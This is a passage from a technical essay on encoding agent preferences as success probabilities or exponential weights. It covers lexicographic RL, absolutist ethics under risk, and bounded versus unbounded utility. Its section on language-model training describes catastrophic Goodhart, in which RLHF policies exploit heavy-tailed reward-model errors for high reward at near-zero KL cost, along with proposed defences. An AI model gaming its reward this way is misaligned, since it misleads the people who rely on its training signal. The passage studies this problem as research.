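The linear encoding then works for gambles. Give a punctual arrival a success probability of 1, an arrival that is m minutes late 1 − εm, and a collision 0. A plan that arrives m minutes late unless it has a collision, which happens with probability p, succeeds with probability

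(1 − p)(1 − εm)

As long as p and m are real numbers, the option with the lower p is always preferred, and m breaks ties. The standard gamble again has an answer, because arriving one minute late is as bad as a collision risk of ε. A single probability therefore encodes the priority exactly, but its values are not all real numbers. Replacing ε with a small real number such as 0.000001 restores the ordinary trade-off, in which one minute of delay is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of collision.

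### One objective at a time

Most engineers avoid the problem by keeping the objectives separate. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to maximise a first reward, then to maximise a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. They prove that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies and apply them to safety constraints. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent of this kind that first minimises its expected number of norm violations, then maximises reward.

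In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the planner computes the best achievable value for the first objective, keeps only the actions whose values are within a small slack of it, and optimises the second objective using those actions. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same with soft Q-learning, which learns the softened values of the variational objective. In inference terms, each stage gives the rejected actions a prior probability of 0 and solves an ordinary problem. No stage needs an infinite reward, but the procedure uses several models in sequence instead of one probability.

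With no slack, the result is the exact lexicographic order. Learned values are noisy, however, so exact ties almost never occur, and without slack the lower objectives would have no influence. Slack solves this but makes the agent's preferences inconsistent. Suppose three actions have collision risks of 0, 0.08% and 0.16% and delays of 2, 1 and 0, and the slack is 0.1%. The agent prefers the second action to the first and the third to the second, because the risks in each pair differ by less than the slack and the riskier action is faster. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by more than the slack. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function, real-valued or not, can represent them.

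Slack can also add up over time. An agent that accepts 0.001 extra expected collisions at each of 1,000 steps may cause one extra collision on average.

Newer work tries to make the approach more practical. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LPPG-RL* that earlier methods either need hand-tuned thresholds or work only in discrete problems, and they propose a policy-gradient method instead. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that learns from repeated choices, and finds that filtering options by priority has a statistical advantage over combining the objectives into one score. Part of the bound on the agent's losses grows with the number of objectives, m, for the combined score but only with √m for filtering, provided the objectives satisfy the paper's strictest condition on trade-offs.

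### Are absolute priorities worth keeping?

Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty in ethics. Some moral theories, for example, forbid punishing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such theories should handle actions that might break the rule. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers and rejects all of them.

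If any risk at all triggers the rule, lower priorities almost never count, because almost every action has some chance of breaking a serious rule. A court could never convict anyone, and the delivery robot would never leave the depot. If only certainty triggers the rule, the rule almost never applies.

The third answer makes the rule absolute above a threshold, such as a 1% risk. Huemer objects that two actions can then each be permissible, whether or not one does the other, even though doing both is forbidden. For example, two independent risks of 0.9% combine to about 1.8%. Applying the threshold to whole sequences of actions does not help much. If courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%, a million convictions at that risk still make it 99.995% likely that they punish at least one innocent person.

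A limit on the risk to each individual avoids this problem but creates a worse one. In Huemer's example, the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in two ways. The limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but permits destroying one of ten cities at random. That attack is certain to kill a million innocent people, but it is permitted because each of the cities' innocent inhabitants faces only a 10% risk.

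Huemer concludes that moral reasons should have finite weights, multiplied by the probability that they apply, which is ordinary expected utility again.

Many philosophers still prefer to ignore small risks. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists eight works that defend absolutist theories this way. One is Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities Under Risk* (2018), which combines a threshold with lexicographic utilities. The resulting theory permits a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny risk of killing someone, but forbids killing someone however many headaches that would prevent.

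Martin Smith points out that the verdict can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore outcomes with a probability below one in 5 million, and a friend with a headache would take a random pill from a pile of 10 million, of which 10 are poisoned. The risk of poisoning is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, so we may ignore them all. If we also count each harmless pill separately, we ignore every possible outcome and can't calculate anything. Lee-Stronach foresaw this problem and proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the likeliest outcome. Smith replies that finer descriptions can still change the verdict.

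Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. He measures abnormality with a ranking function, so splitting an outcome into equally normal parts doesn't make any part more ignorable. A fatal crash on a short, careful drive would need explaining, but drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, so the drive is permissible and offering the pill is not. Smith acknowledges the troubling consequence that an outcome can be abnormal enough to ignore and still be quite probable.

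Smith also uses this distinction to defend violations of continuity. Defenders of the axiom point out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note. He answers that being hit by a car while crossing would need a special explanation, whereas losing a lottery would not, so the two choices differ.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach keep ordinary expected utility instead. As Smith describes it, their approach limits the total harm that headaches can do. In his illustration, one headache has a utility of −1, two together have −1.5, three have −1.75 and so on, never going below −2. If a death has a utility of −20 million, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Preventing one headache justifies a risk of death of up to one in 20 million, and no number of headaches justifies a risk above one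 in 10 million. All the utilities are real numbers, so the linear encoding can represent this kind of priority, including its attitude to risk.

Smith objects that this approach gives different values to different people's wellbeing. With his numbers, preventing the only headache is worth 1, but preventing a million headaches out of two million is worth almost nothing.

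## Can preferences without an upper limit be encoded?

Money, years of life and the number of people helped have no obvious upper limit, so a reward that counts them may not have one either. No linear encoding can represent a reward without an upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the probability of success is aR + b, with a > 0, then R can't exceed (1 − b)/a.

A curve that flattens out, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−R)), maps every reward to a value between 0 and 1 and keeps sure outcomes in order. But only positive affine transformations preserve all rankings of gambles by expected reward, so the sigmoid must change some of them. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 3 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5, but under the sigmoid it succeeds with probability 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the sure reward.

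Dividing every reward by 100 before applying the sigmoid restores the right order, because the sigmoid is nearly straight close to zero. The gamble then succeeds with probability 0.512 and the sure reward with probability 0.507. But now the agent wrongly prefers a sure 300 to an even chance of 1,000 or 0. If rewards have no upper limit, the agent will get some choices wrong whatever number we divide by.

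Delaying a reward has the same effect as dividing it, because Piray puts the discount factor inside the sigmoid. With his γ of 0.95, the sure 3 has a higher chance of success than the gamble if both options give their rewards immediately, but a lower chance if both give them 22 or more steps later.

### Weights instead of probabilities

The exponential encoding needs no floor, but if rewards have no upper limit, no subtraction can make exp(r/α) a valid probability.

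Levine's alternative, mentioned earlier, uses exp(r/α) as a weight on each state and action. This weight, called an unnormalised potential, can be any positive number. The model then needs no optimality variables and becomes a conditional random field, which multiplies the weights along each sequence and divides by the sum of these products over all possible sequences. Levine credits this formulation to Brian Ziebart and notes that the inference steps are identical.

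For a trajectory τ with return G(τ), the posterior probability is

p(τ) exp(G(τ)/α) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(G/α)]

When the weights were probabilities, the normaliser Z was the chance of success and could not exceed 1. Now Z can be any positive number, and the posterior exists only if Z is finite.

An upper limit on the return is enough to keep Z finite. Low returns cannot make Z infinite, because a negative return has a weight below 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 in a one-step problem, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) bounds Z between 1 and exp(1/α), and conditioning changes any action's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/α). Without an upper limit, Z is finite only if high returns become rare faster than their weights grow.

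### A finite mean is not enough

Every reward in this table has a finite mean, so an agent that maximises expected reward can rank it.

| Source of the reward | Expected reward | Z is finite when |
|---|---|---|
| x, where x is standard normal | 0 | always |
| x², where x is standard normal | 1 | α is above 2 |
| Logarithm of a St Petersburg payoff | 1.39 | α is above 1 |
| x, where x exceeds any v ≥ 1 with chance 1/v³ | 1.5 | never |
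| 1 per step, with a 1% chance of ending after each | 100 | α is above about 99.5 |

For x², the normaliser is

Z = ∫ exp(x²/α) × exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx

The combined exponent is −x²(1/2 − 1/α), which falls as x moves away from zero only if α is above 2. Then Z = 1/√(1 − 2/α), which is 1.41 at α = 4 and 4.58 at α = 2.1. The posterior is still normal, with variance 2 at α = 4 and 21 at α = 2.1. At α = 2 its density would have to be constant over the whole real line, which is impossible for a probability distribution.

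In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2^k if that happens on toss k, which has probability 2^−k. Each possible k adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing the logarithm of the payoff. The expected natural logarithm is 1.39, so by this measure the game is worth the same as a sure payment of 4.

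The exponential encoding partly undoes Bernoulli's logarithm. The weight of a payoff of 2^k is 2^(k/α), so

Z = Σ 2^−k × 2^(k/α)

At α = 1, every term is 1, so the sum is infinite again. At α = 2, the terms are 2^(−k/2) and add up to Z = 2.41. An agent that conditions on success then values the game at α log Z = 1.76, equivalent to a sure payment of 5.83. At α = 1.1, the equivalent payment is about 20.

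The fourth reward in the table has a Pareto distribution, whose upper tail shrinks only as a power of x. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so Z is infinite at every temperature. This is easy to miss in a simulation. At α = 100, the density times the weight falls until x = 400 and then rises. The chance of a reward above 400 is one in 64 million, so a million random draws will probably give an average weight of about 1.015.

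The effect of an infinite Z depends on whether the agent can choose x. If the environment draws x at random, the variational objective with fixed dynamics uses the mean, 1.5, which is finite. Conditioning on success gives an infinite score both to this gamble and to one that pays 100 more in every case, so the agent can't rank the second above the first.

The variational objective also fails if x is instead an action and the Pareto distribution is the agent's prior over actions. The agent can then change the odds of x, and the best achievable value of expected reward minus α times the KL divergence is α log Z, which is infinite. Active inference has an even stricter requirement because, as shown earlier, its preference prior can't exist at any β if infinitely many outcomes have rewards above some fixed level, however improbable those outcomes are.

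For a risk-averse agent, the danger is instead rewards with no lower limit. In *Optimal Batching with Abandonment*, Wang and Pang (2026) study a manager who accumulates items and must decide when to process the batch. Waiting makes the batch larger, but stored items cost money and may leave. Both the reward for a batch and the cost of storing it grow without limit as the number of items increases.

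The risk-seeking score, which has the same form as conditioning on success, causes no problem here. At most one item arrives per period, so a manager who always processes the batch at 20 items, for example, can never earn more than the reward for 20. The risk-averse score exponentiates the costs, and Wang and Pang warn that its average may diverge. They prevent this by limiting how much the calculation can raise the probability of any bad event relative to its true probability.

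### Small rewards over a long life

The last row of the table shows that a ceiling on each reward is not enough if the number of steps has no limit. Suppose every step pays r and the process continues after each step with probability γ. At α = 1,

Z = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(N−1) exp(rN), summed over lifetimes N = 1, 2, 3, …

Each extra step in a lifetime multiplies its probability by γ and its weight by exp(r). The sum of probability times weight over all lifetimes is therefore finite only if γ exp(r) is below 1, and it then equals (1 − γ)exp(r)/(1 − γ exp(r)). At γ = 0.99, r must be below about 0.01.

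Close to that limit, conditioning on success greatly lengthens the expected lifetime. The true average is 100 steps, but given success it is about 199 steps when r = 0.005 and almost 20,000 when r = 0.01.

The survival-based method of Milosevic and colleagues avoids the infinite sum because, as described earlier, it exponentiates only one reward, taken at a random step and divided by 1 − γ. The weight is therefore at most

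exp(Rmax / [α(1 − γ)])

which is finite at every positive temperature. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and no violations, the total over a random lifetime averages 100 but can be arbitrarily large. The single reward divided by 1 − γ is 100 in every run.

The resulting weight can still be enormous. At α = 1 it is exp(100), about 3 × 10⁴³. If each step gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, an agent that conditioned on success would value the process at 99.3, although its mean is 50. Milosevic and colleagues avoid this by using the variational objective, which depends on the mean. Their method still requires an upper limit on the reward at each step.

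### Heavy tails in language-model training

Exponential weights also appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A reward model, trained on people's judgments, gives each of the language model's answers a reward r. Training maximises the expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the exact optimum as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/α) as an unnormalised likelihood. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026.

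Developers hope the penalty will keep training from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can't when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that exp(sx) × P(reward > x) grows without limit for every positive s. The average weight Z is at least exp(x/α) × P(reward > x) for every x, so a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every temperature α.

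Their proof constructs policies that get a high reward almost for free. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward, and the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[1/P(reward > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10, using the earlier Pareto reward and an exponential distribution with the same mean, 1.5.

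| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, exponential reward | KL divergence, Pareto reward | Rényi divergence, Pareto reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 6.6 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 6.7 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The mean of the Pareto reward rises from 1.5 to 16.5 in both rows. (The last column uses Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative measure discussed below.)

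A high reward from such a policy does not guarantee high utility. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence, yet are no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility rise without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound.

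Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time and found mostly light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They acknowledge that a model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its reward can't strictly have a heavy tail. The normaliser is then always finite, but a few extreme rewards can still dominate it.

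The assumption of independence has drawn the most criticism. In the forum discussion *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, one commenter objected that without it we can predict almost nothing about the true utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the result depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and gives an example in which the true goal falls to zero faster when the error has a lighter tail. So a light tail does not guarantee a good result when the error depends on the goal.

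Another response is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. As the table shows, it rises where the KL divergence vanishes. Under a limit on Rényi divergence of order 2, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer by a number proportional to

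max(r − t, 0)

where t is a threshold that depends on the limit. This weight grows only in proportion to the reward, so its average is finite whenever the mean reward is.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. They find a similar safeguard in best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so the researchers artificially made the tails heavier for some experiments. Rényi penalties then kept the learned reward closer to the intended one than a KL penalty did.

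A third option is to transform the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces it with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. This is the chance of matching or beating a random target, as in Castagnoli and LiCalzi's interpretation of utility. Quantiles lie between 0 and 1, so Z is finite, as it is for any function of the quantile that has an upper bound. Some functions without an upper bound also give a finite Z. For example, with a continuous reward, −log(1 − quantile) gives a Z of 2 at α = 2.

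However, transforming the reward changes the preferences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits have a heavy tail. If the designer clips profits to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to care how far a gain or loss falls outside it. Clipping is harmless only if the designer didn't want the agent to pursue those extremes.

### Should utilities have a limit?

An encoding that requires an upper limit loses nothing if rational preferences always have one. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, and Peter Fishburn later showed that the axioms imply an upper limit on utility. Savage requires the agent to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If utilities had no upper limit, some of these acts would resemble the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is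 infinite.

The essay *Utility need not be bounded* accepts the theorem but proposes weaker axioms, which support the same construction of probability and utility as Savage's. They allow everything his allow, and also permit unbounded utilities. The disagreement is therefore about which acts and preferences a theory must cover, which mathematics alone can't settle.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that unlimited preferences cause trouble in practice. Its character Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A version of the game that pays nothing if it runs past n tosses is worth n dollars to her, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. But the game always pays a finite sum, so she would prefer any outcome that is better than every finite sum to the ticket. So no outcome, finite or infinite, is worth exactly as much to her as the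 ticket.

A stranger then offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for one to a separate, identical game. The trip to meet him costs $50, so it looks worthwhile. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum to her, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused and lost the $50 whatever his ticket had paid.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, and an agent would prefer one option to another whichever answer it learned, then it should already prefer that option. Savage's principle covers only finitely many answers, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it apply equally to the infinite version. A linear encoding satisfies both principles, because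 an option's chance of success is the average of its chances under the different answers.

Their argument doesn't rule out infinite utilities. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents a related class of preferences with lexicographically ordered sequences of bounded real numbers. An agent can therefore have absolute priorities, as long as the value at each level is bounded.

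An upper limit has its own drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each further swap also multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

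The whole series of swaps looks terrible even though each one looks good. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has at least one of three consequences: it rules out some swap however large the improvement (timidity), it recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a huge payoff (recklessness), or it allows preferences that are not transitive, such as cycles. An agent that maximises expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper limit, and reckless exactly when it has none.

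A linear encoding of a bounded utility is therefore timid. The modeller can change when the agent stops swapping, but the agent always stops eventually. For example, if n years are encoded as a success probability of n/(n + 1), the agent stops after the third swap, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. If the probability is n/(n + 1,000,000), it stops after the ninth, with a chance of a billion years.

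Beckstead and Thomas also object that timidity can make a choice depend on distant events that the agent can't affect. Suppose the success probability is N/(N + 1,000), where N is the total number of good lives that ever exist. The agent can either add 1,000 good lives for sure or take a 55% chance of adding 5,000. If there are no other lives, the sure option is better, with a success probability of 0.50 compared with 0.46 for the gamble. If a million people lived good lives long ago, the gamble is better, because the success probability is almost linear in N over the range that the agent can affect.

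Recklessness is also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible dominance principles and makes any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, better than every sure finite one. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can reasonably set it aside in those cases.

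The same dilemma arises for bad outcomes, and the exponential encoding gives opposite answers under its two objectives. Suppose each year of suffering has a reward of −1. One option gives a 50% chance of a million years of suffering, and the other a 51% chance of 10 years. Under the variational objective with fixed dynamics, the options score −500,000 and −5.1, so the agent chooses the second. This objective puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be, so it is reckless in the negative sense, meaning that the agent would accept any fixed amount of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough amount.

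Conditioning on success at α = 1 gives −0.69 for the first option and −0.71 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the first, risking a million years of suffering instead of ten to lower the chance of suffering by one percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the badness of suffering has a limit, since later years of a bad life don't seem to matter less than earlier ones. If they are right, conditioning on success misrepresents preferences about suffering, even though every weight is a valid probability.
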